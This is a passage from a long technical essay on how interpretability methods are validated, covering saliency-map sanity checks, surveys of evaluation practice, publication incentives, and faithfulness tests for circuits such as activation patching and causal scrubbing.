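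They therefore built tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes (here, the espresso) and ignore the other, so they knew that a correct map should mark only the espresso. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map did this, while the random network's map marked both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result. In another task, a network had to detect whether someone had deleted the bottom half of a digit, and the guided backpropagation maps for the trained and random networks again differed clearly.

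These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They do not make it safe for the uses that worried Adebayo and colleagues, because a radiologist usually has ordinary images whose correct answer isn't known, and the X-ray maps looked the same whether or not the network had been trained. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example maps that readers compare by eye. They accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods.

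Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures similarity. For two patches A and B with means μ and variances σ², and covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C1)] × [(2σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)]

C1 and C2 are small constants. Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.05 and C2 is 0.0009. If the patches are identical, their covariance is also 0.05 and the second factor is 1. If they are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the second factor is 0.0009/0.1009, or less than 0.01. Since a low score counts as a pass, a method that produced fresh random noise for every network would do almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from this resemblance rather than from sensitivity to what the network learned.

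Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes change little when layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay blank on the map when only the later layers are random. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising one layer may barely change the output. These arguments apply best to the intermediate steps of the cascade and are less able to explain why a map would stay the same after every layer is random.

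Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain why randomisation disagreed with an occlusion test, in which they replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the change in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients under occlusion. Several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the result. They also did no retraining for the occlusion test, although blurring keeps the altered images closer to normal ones than deleting pixels does.

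Standard integrated gradients would have failed the test when similarity was measured with SSIM, but passed with signed rank correlation. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the method with and without its standard last step, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the reference. Without the multiplication, the maps of a randomised network looked random, and their SSIM was little more than half as high as with it. Signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. The drawback of dropping the multiplication is that the credits no longer add up to the change in the output.

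Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that results for images did not carry over to text. Both versions passed with BERT, a language model, when it judged whether film reviews were positive. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the credits over that list. Positive and negative credits tended to cancel, leaving little trace of the input in the total.

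Grad-CAM shows how much the original verdicts depended on judgement. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation, yet Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM and failed guided backpropagation. They had reason to, since the Grad-CAM maps changed visibly and on other measures, but a researcher who applied SSIM with a fixed cut-off would have given both methods the same verdict.

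### Problems with retraining

ROAR also drew criticism, first from the reviewers whose reports NeurIPS (2019) published. One asked what it measures, since users want to understand the network they have and ROAR evaluates newly trained ones. The reviewer imagined a network that identifies digits only from a mark in the corner of each image. A faithful map would highlight that corner. After ROAR deleted the mark, the new network would learn to read the digit itself, so accuracy would stay high and the faithful map would score badly.

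Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If two groups of pixels contain the same information, deleting one group does not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on that group. They tested deleting several different fractions of the pixels because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original network, which would make a good score stronger evidence than a bad one.

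Later work weakened that argument. Two of the 2019 reviewers had suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps and asked for a test on Grad-CAM, which produces blurry patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing maps without using the image or the network. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another filter, which spreads out the brightest spots, improved it in 74.

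One of their control experiments suggests why. They deleted half the pixels in photographs of birds, either scattered at random or in one randomly placed rectangle. Retrained networks scored 70.99% with scattered deletions and 28.15% with the rectangle. When 90% of the pixels were deleted, the scores were 61.95% and 5.33%. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

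Hooker and colleagues had used only scattered pixels as their random control. That control was easy to beat, which makes the failure of the standard methods more striking. It also makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. They noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of the advantage may come from the shape of the deleted region. Measuring how much would require a rectangle control on the same datasets.

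A blurred map may still be a better guide to where the object is, but Song and colleagues argue that a better score does not show that a map contains more information about the network. In their two-pixel example, the label always equals the first pixel and the second is irrelevant. Some maps mark the first pixel and some mark the second, depending on the network. If a processing step rewrites every map to mark the first, ROAR always deletes the pixel that matters and the score improves, although the maps no longer depend on the network.

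### Use of the tests after 2018

Weight randomisation became so common that Binder and colleagues complained that researchers were treating it as the only criterion for accepting or rejecting a method. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023), for example, introduced a new saliency method and included the test as part of its qualitative evidence, alongside example maps. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed the test because visual inspection was misleading, so it loses some of its value when used this way.

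Retraining tests also spread, but mostly at a smaller scale. Song and colleagues cite eleven papers from 2019 to 2025 that used ROAR to compare methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied it to 8 methods at 5 deletion fractions with 3 repeats, for a total of 120 training runs. It used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, because that many runs on ImageNet were infeasible. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also ran the test only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. In that test, deleting up to 70% of the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did not lower accuracy. The paper also found that smoothing its own method's maps raised their score, two years before Song and colleagues examined the effect systematically.

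Many papers avoided retraining. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) compared methods mainly by *insertion* and *deletion*, which track the network's confidence as a program adds or removes the highest-ranked parts of an input. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) used the same two scores. Hooker and colleagues' 0.5% result is a reason to distrust them, since confidence can collapse just because the altered image looks strange. But they test the original network, while ROAR, as the reviewer objected, tests a retrained one. Saving computation is therefore not the only reason to prefer them.

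The reviewed methods also stayed in use. Kasmi and colleagues built their method on integrated gradients and unsquared *SmoothGrad*, and compared it with the gradient, integrated gradients, *SmoothGrad* and Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.113 for both insertion and deletion, so its overall score, the difference between the two, was zero.

Guided backpropagation survived too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested it on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored, mostly by eye, how strongly the maps responded to randomisation, and guided backpropagation got 7 points on one network, 5 on another and 1 on the third. They concluded that the result depends more on the network than on the method. But EfficientDet-D0, the network where it got 7, contains no ReLUs, the units at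 which guided backpropagation differs from the gradient. The two methods are therefore identical on that network, and the high score is not evidence for the guided version.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the weight randomisation test on existing networks trained on COCO, a large and complex dataset. The shuffled-label test required new training, so they switched to a smaller set of marine debris images to save time. Later, researchers who lacked the resources for the full ROAR test also ran a reduced version.

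The computing a test requires is a much weaker explanation for when the tests first appeared. Hooker and colleagues posted ROAR in June 2018, four months before the full paper on weight randomisation, although a short workshop paper on randomisation also appeared that year. Guided backpropagation was by then more than three years old. The delay may partly reflect the time it took to think of the randomisation test, but researchers had already published work on networks with random weights in 2011. The field also didn't have to wait for outsiders, because Kim had helped to develop one of the methods under examination. Some researchers were slow to use the test even after it was published. In 2023, five years later, Padmanabhan and colleagues knew of no earlier randomisation test on object detectors, although the weight version needs only a downloaded network.

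## 2020 to 2026: what papers report, and what publication rewards

The lack of randomisation tests on object detectors could be an oversight confined to that subfield. To find out how common such gaps are, several teams have counted the checks reported in hundreds or thousands of papers.

### Anecdotes and measurements

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title. Of the 361 relevant papers, 312 introduced a new way to explain a machine-learning model. In 33% of these, the only evidence was anecdotal, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users. Experts from the intended field of use, such as doctors, took part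 in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all 312 papers.

Evaluation practice improved slightly over the period. The share of papers with quantitative evaluations rose and the share with only anecdotes fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

But a quantitative evaluation did not necessarily test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, including *correctness*, their term for faithfulness, and *coherence*, or plausibility, which means agreement with what people already believe about the subject. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve, and coherence was one of the two most common choices. A researcher might measure the coherence of a saliency map by calculating how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

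Few papers used random controls. Nauta and colleagues' catalogue of evaluation methods lists about 60 papers that compared explanations with domain knowledge, about 30 that deleted inputs in order of importance, and five that randomised a model's weights. Three things help explain the low number. Adebayo and colleagues published the randomisation test only in 2018, the test does not suit every kind of explanation, and Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, where some researchers may have reported it. But most of the papers come from the later years (only eight date from 2014 or 2015), so many research teams could have used the test and apparently didn't.

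Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 later explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, at three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 74% as claiming to compare their work with existing methods. These percentages are approximate, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The results suggest that researchers now test faithfulness more often, although the two teams counted different things and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests.

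### Tests with people

Many researchers say their explanations help people understand a model, but only a test with people can confirm this. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 explainable AI papers in Scopus, a large database of publications, for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback". They read the 253 papers that matched, and 128 of them (0.7% of the 18,254) reported some kind of study with people.

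The true share is probably higher. The search matched a word like "human" or "user" followed closely by one from a list that included "experiment", "test" and "interview", but not "study". It would therefore miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", and any paper that described its user test only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be only 7%.

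Teams that examined fewer papers in more detail found user tests more often, but still in a clear minority of papers. Nauta and colleagues found them in 22%. Moshkovitz and colleagues report 11% for the three machine-learning conferences and almost 20% for papers at a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025.

Some of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and several others relied on only two or three experts. In many papers, researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. These tests measure whether people like an explanation, which can differ from whether it helps them predict or correct a model.

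### Selected successes in genomics

The genomics guidelines described earlier, by Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), draw on a much larger full-text review. The researchers used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of them checked the model's output for 100 papers and agreed with 98% of it.

In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments. Most described one to three cases in which an explanation matched known biology, typically without saying whether the researchers had examined other cases or found any failures. The search terms included "attention mechanism", a standard component of many networks, so some of these papers may not have offered an explanation.

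To show why a few successes prove little, Zhou, Huang and Li tested five interpretability methods on three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Laboratory data already show the short stretches of DNA, called motifs, where each protein binds. For each DNA sequence, the researchers measured how much the stretch that a method rated most important overlapped with the true motif.

The results varied greatly by protein. On one model, every method had a median overlap above 50% for the protein CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences. A researcher could still have picked a few sequences with a good match and published those.

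The explanations may have been faithful despite these failures. SP1 and TBP bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and the researchers chose them because a model might rely on that mix and ignore the motif. A faithful explanation of such a model would also miss the motif. Either way, the explanation would mislead a biologist looking for binding sites, but the remedy would be a better model if the model ignored the motif, and a better interpretability method if the explanation was unfaithful.

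The methods also disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation between two methods' importance scores was at most 0.37, where 1 means they rank the DNA letters identically. Some disagreement is legitimate because different methods can measure different things, as the gradient and gradient × input did in the earlier two-input example. But when researchers run only one method, readers cannot see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

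### Causal claims in mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out a network's internal computations, often make causal claims. For example, a chatbot might refuse fewer harmful requests when a researcher switches off its supposed harm detector. To conclude that the detector normally causes refusals, the researcher has to assume, among other things, that switching it off did not disrupt another part of the network that produces them. Economists call this an *identification assumption*, and their papers normally state such assumptions openly.

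Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed some informally. In five, the researchers treated a validation score, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions that would justify this. Three others did so in part. The two that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

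Two people then independently coded a sample of 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section on assumptions in any paper. Either 19 or 26 of the papers gave a score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

This is much weaker evidence than the total of 30 suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract does not usually show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The main evidence is therefore the ten papers whose main text was available, all coded by one person. Lin and Liu also chose these ten to support their argument, and warn against using them to estimate how common the problem is.

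If the pattern holds more widely, computing costs cannot explain it, because writing down an assumption requires no computation. Someone does have to work out what the assumptions are, and few researchers will do this if neither readers nor reviewers expect it.

Reports in other areas of machine learning also leave things out. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on language models whose weights are public, chosen at random from 64. Only four mention more than one training run or give the spread of results across runs. Repeating a large training run is very expensive, but developers could at least state that they did only one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used AI agents to re-run interpretability research and found that missing statistical significance was the most common consistency failure.

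### How skipping a free check can pay

Incentives could produce these gaps even if every check took no effort. Suppose a team is about to submit a paper on a new saliency method and could run a random control in an afternoon. The team thinks its method has a one-in-four chance of failing the control. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of such papers when the control is missing, 35% when the method passes it, and 5% when the method fails. Running the control and reporting the result either way would lower the paper's expected chance of acceptance from 30% to 27.5%.

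| What the team does | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Skips the control | 30% |
| Runs it and reports the result either way | 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 5% = 27.5% |
| Runs it and reports only a pass | 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 30% = 33.75% |

With these invented numbers, honest reporting slightly lowers the team's chances of acceptance, and hiding a failure raises them. If reviewers accepted only 10% of papers without the control, running it and reporting the result honestly would be much better than skipping it, and hiding a failure would bring almost no benefit. The example also shows why every audit above is limited, since a reader of a paper without a control cannot tell whether the researchers never ran it or ran it and left out a bad result.

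The example assumes several things about publishing, and the evidence for them is uneven. There is good evidence that conferences publish many new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that a new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers they studied, and Nauta and colleagues found that 86% of the relevant papers they collected introduced one. But both teams looked only at published papers, so their figures do not show that novelty made acceptance more likely.

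In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that a paper can be accepted purely because its method is new, while practical demonstrations may be dismissed as "merely engineering". This is the opinion of twelve researchers who know the field well, and they give no acceptance rates to support it. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Actionability here means practical usefulness, which was the workshop's theme, so the figure does not measure how many submissions lacked validation.

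Citations are another reward. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a citation network of 185,384 papers built around two leading language-processing conferences. A randomly chosen interpretability or analysis paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. The study did not compare interpretability papers that had thorough validation with those that lacked it, so it does not show whether citations give researchers an incentive to skip validation.

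There is less evidence that a failed check can get a paper rejected. Zhou, Huang and Li found that researchers in genomics seldom report failures, which is what we would expect if failures led to rejection. But researchers may also leave failures out because nobody expects to see them, or because they never looked for any. None of these studies compares reviewers' decisions on similar papers with and without a failed check, which would be needed to settle the question.

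The claim that reviewers lack an agreed standard has indirect support. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language processing and list standardised, robust methods among what interpretability research still lacks. Neither team surveyed people as reviewers. But if many users of these methods do not know how to check an explanation well, reviewers probably find it hard to insist on a good check.

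The claim that negative results are hard to publish is mostly opinion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues made it as part of their case for a conference track for refutations. The history of saliency maps partly contradicts it, because NeurIPS, a top machine-learning conference, accepted both of the Google Brain critiques. But those papers tested methods that were already widely used. A researcher whose own unpublished method fails a test has a less interesting result to report. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a 2025 forum post, but that doesn't show a conference would have rejected them.

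### What surveys reveal about motives

None of these surveys covered why researchers had skipped a check. Moshkovitz and colleagues came closest by asking people why they had chosen their method and how they had evaluated its explanations. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice. About half (52.9%) chose a method because it was easy to implement or had good documentation, 47.1% because it was popular, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing.

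Eight of the 34 respondents said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it based on their expectations. Thirteen had run some kind of sanity check, and four had done a user study. Still, 76.5% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Satisfied respondents may see little reason to test a method further, but the survey had no question about this.

The answers fit the view that software and documentation strongly influence which methods people use, and suggest that some people skip checks because they don't know which ones to run. But the sample is small, about 70% of the respondents worked in universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. They also suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive, but describe this as anecdotal.

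### The case for messy evidence in early work

Some researchers consider it reasonable to postpone rigorous work while a field is young. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes their view that gathering evidence messily is more efficient for now than stopping to develop deeper theories. Potts disagrees, and compares AI researchers who reject theory to epidemiologists who think they don't need genetics. But he also wants interpretability to remain "creative, chaotic", with wild experiments alongside careful theoretical work.

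This debate is about evidence versus theory, and validation does not belong wholly to either side. A random control is a quick way to gather evidence, and researchers can run one without a theory of how neural networks represent concepts. Researchers who prefer messy evidence therefore have no obvious reason to skip random controls.

A better argument for postponing user studies is that an early test could lead a team to abandon a faithful method because its first version was hard to read. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from research on software design that early user tests can lead designers to drop creative ideas or promote poor ones. They also cite researchers who worry that users prefer simple explanations that match their expectations.

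Orgad and colleagues summarise a related defence from the researcher David Bau, who thinks curiosity should guide interpretability research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work is valuable and do not ask for immediate applications, but argue that the field would have more impact if researchers kept track of what their findings allow people to do.

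Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the more pessimistic objection that many current methods may be too flawed to be worth building careful foundations for, and that researchers should discard them and try something else. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations that would also apply to future methods. Researchers would also need a test to decide which methods to discard.

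These defences are most convincing when a check is expensive and researchers present their findings as hypotheses. Researchers rarely did the latter in the small sample of ten papers that Lin and Liu examined. Two abstracts made explicit causal claims and the other eight implied them. An exploratory paper can use causal language, but then readers can't easily tell that the researchers consider the claim provisional.

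### Proposals for new reporting rules

Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers would list each assumption, the evidence for it, what finding would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it were false. In the chatbot example, one assumption is that switching off the harm detector does not damage the network in general. The researchers could test this with the comparison against random components described earlier.

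Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not a science of causes. They reply that researchers can avoid the requirement by avoiding causal language. The second is that formal rules are premature. They reply that an experiment depends on its assumptions even if nobody writes them down. The third is that researchers would paste in standard paragraphs without thinking. Lin and Liu suggest guidance to help reviewers recognise this, but that answer is less convincing if reviewers disagree about what a good check is.

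Zhou, Huang and Li take clinical trials as their model because trials have to report adverse events as well as successes. They sort their recommendations by effort, starting with steps that take little extra work. Researchers should first apply at least three types of interpretability method, measure how well these agree, and compare the results with random importance scores and shuffled DNA sequences. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, the researchers should stop there. Otherwise they should go on to computational tests of faithfulness, then to laboratory experiments on a representative sample of cases.

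The researchers would publicly register which cases they planned to test before those experiments, and report every result afterwards. This addresses the problem in the worked example, where the team reports a control only if its method passes. The other recommendations make controls more common but do not stop a team from hiding a failure.

Zhou, Huang and Li argue that methods with mathematical guarantees, such as integrated gradients, still need computational tests. The guarantees concern properties such as whether the scores add up correctly, so a method can satisfy them and still fail to find a binding site. They also argue that laboratory experiments can't replace the computational tests, because laboratories can test only a handful of predictions and tend to choose the most promising ones, so the failures stay hidden.

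Lee and colleagues' three standards, mentioned earlier, are more general. Besides being falsifiable, an interpretability claim should be *predictive*, so that it can be used to predict what the model will do in new conditions, and *reproducible*, which for them includes holding up on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that activates before the model chooses a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't be used to tell which. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two.

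The researchers rated four families of methods against these three standards, and none fully met them all. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model's internal weighting links one word to another, met none. Probes fully met only the reproducibility standard, which sparse autoencoders failed. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they show how hard the standards would be to meet if conferences enforced them.

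Orgad and colleagues would add a comparison with ordinary alternatives. In their view, researchers who claim that an interpretability method helps to control a model should show that it works better than rewriting the prompt or giving the model some extra training. They call comparing it only with other interpretability methods "grading on a curve".

Most of these rules would make papers more work to write without giving researchers any more reward for that work. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore also want reviewers to treat a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. A researcher could then publish a good test of someone else's method without inventing a new method.

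## 2021 to 2024: causal tests of circuits and their cheaper approximations

Circuit research started with better evidence than saliency maps offered, because its basic tool is an intervention. The best-studied circuit dates from 2022, when Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Wang and colleagues traced the model's ability to do this task to a set of *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in a text to another.

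### Patching and its approximation

Activation patching works as follows for this task:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the bag, so that the right answer is "John", and store every activation.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value.
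4. Measure how much the gap between the two names has changed.

A large change means that the activation carries information about which name is repeated. The experiment does not show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both sentences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

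GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the sentence has 15 tokens (words, a comma and a start marker), so patching every head at every position takes 12 × 12 × 15 = 2,160 forward passes for one pair of sentences. This is manageable for such a small model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Each activation would need its own pass.

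*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once. Let a be an activation on the original sentence and a′ its value on the corrupted one:

exact effect = gap with a replaced by a′ − gap on the original sentence

estimate = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the gap with respect to a)

The estimate multiplies each change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the gap responds to that change, and adds up the products. One forward pass on each sentence provides the activations, and a single backward pass provides every gradient. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the whole job takes about as much as four forward passes instead of 2,160. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, on a 100-token prompt.

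The estimate treats the network as linear, and Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which it misses important components. The first involves attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much a head draws on each word. Suppose patching would change an underlying score from 6 to −6. The weight would fall from 0.998 to 0.002, a drop of about 0.995. But the curve relating score to weight has a slope of only about 0.0025 at 6, so the estimated drop is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

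The second situation occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the effects are +10 and −9, the total is 1. An approximation that overstates the second effect by about 10% gives roughly +10 and −10, so the component seems irrelevant. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

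False alarms matter less than missed components, because a researcher can patch the highest-ranked components exactly and discard those that have no effect. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put an upper bound on any effect they have missed. In tests on models with up to 12 billion weights, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried.

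Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then test more rigorously. He warned that it works badly for large activations such as the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used it to estimate the importance of every *edge*, or connection between two components. They then removed the least important edges and took the rest as the circuit. This beat the existing automated methods, but it used an exploratory estimate to select the circuit.

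### Causal scrubbing

Patching can show that a component matters, but researchers usually also want to say what it computes. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test for such claims. The paper criticised the ad hoc methods researchers used to judge explanations and aimed for one procedure that would suit almost any hypothesis.

Take a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers and C plays no part. The test has five steps:

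1. Write the hypothesis as a graph, with a node for each supposed calculation, and match each node to a component.
2. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
3. Working back from the output, replace each component's activation with its activation on a random input that gives the matching node the same value. The activation of A may come from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3. The activation of B may not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.
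4. Replace the activations of components that supposedly play no part, such as C, with activations from any random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and measure how well the network still performs.

The swaps also apply further back. If A uses only the first number, for example, the second and third numbers that reach A can come from a different input. The score compares the network's loss (its average error) after these swaps with two other losses:

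performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should do no harm and the score should be about 100%.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small model that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers believed that two heads checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, while a third checked that no bracket closed before it opened. They then added claims about where these heads got their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with these claims for the first two heads only, 84% with those for the third head only, and 72% with those for all three.

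The score fell partly because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. At the other extreme, a hypothesis with one node for the whole network permits no swaps and scores 100%. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a score unless they also know how specific the hypothesis was.

The second trial tested an explanation of *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model should predict "ley". In the standard account, one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses this record to find the earlier "Durs" and copy what followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave it more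 information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads separately. The revised account recovered 86%. The test exposed gaps in a popular explanation, although revisions that let more information through tend to raise the score anyway.

### Weaknesses of the test and its authors' replies

A wrong hypothesis can pass because the score is based on average loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 on one input and 3 on another, and the swaps change these to 3 and 1. The network now behaves differently on both inputs, but its average loss is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. This can only happen if the network is imperfect, since swaps cannot improve a loss that is already zero.

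Comparing the outputs input by input would catch the problem. The researchers preferred the average because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and an explanation of why the network performs well should not have to reproduce it. They suggested instead having an adversary add whichever details to the hypothesis would change the score most. This would make cancellation harder to miss but add work to an already laborious test.

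This test can't distinguish some hypotheses. If every chemistry question in the data is about poison, a chemistry detector and a harm detector allow the same swaps. A node labelled "sorts the list" will also pass whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. For researchers who care about the algorithm, the test's developers suggest dividing the node into steps, so that the test can reject wrong ones. One of the developers later regretted calling the method a test of hypotheses. He preferred to say it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the network does.

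Writing a full hypothesis also takes effort, because the researcher has to specify every calculation and connection that matters. The data must contain suitable inputs to swap, and these can be rare. Redwood Research gives the example of text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a surname at three others, which probably occurs only once on the web. The standard version also requires exact matches, so it handles continuous quantities badly.

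### Why few researchers used it

In 2022 the Redwood Research team expected causal scrubbing to be a large part of its future interpretability work. A few months later the team gave up interpretability, partly because of the results. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a review under the team's post that there had been little follow-up. He suspected this was because the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes people's explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers aren't very focused on whether their explanations are faithful. He added that the team had failed to convince many people that a low score meant a serious flaw.

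Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method on many toy models with decent success. In one case, an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) held up well. The commenter agreed that consistently poor scores were partly why others had not adopted the method.

Compute may explain why researchers avoided causal scrubbing on larger models. The procedure follows every path through the graph, and Redwood confirmed that in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) described tests of this type as often intractable in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and left them out of their experiments. But compute is a poor explanation for small models and simple hypotheses. Lack of software was a limited obstacle too,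 because although Redwood did not release its code at first, one reader wrote a basic version in a weekend.

Shlegeris's second reason matches the earlier example of a team that improves its chances of publication by skipping a control. His account is rare first-hand testimony about incentives, though by then he thought faithful explanations of realistic models were infeasible and wished he had never worked on them. Researchers also had more respectable reasons to hesitate. Shlegeris admitted he didn't know what a score of 20% or 50% meant, and an early commenter worried that the test's bar was too high. A researcher whose circuit scores 50% cannot easily decide whether to publish the explanation, improve it or abandon it.

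### Small changes to the faithfulness test

Most circuit papers used a simpler test. Wang and colleagues kept the IOI circuit, replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences, and measured how much of the gap between the two names remained. The answer was 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated this test with small changes, each of which seemed reasonable:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
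|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one other sentence instead of averages | Lower |
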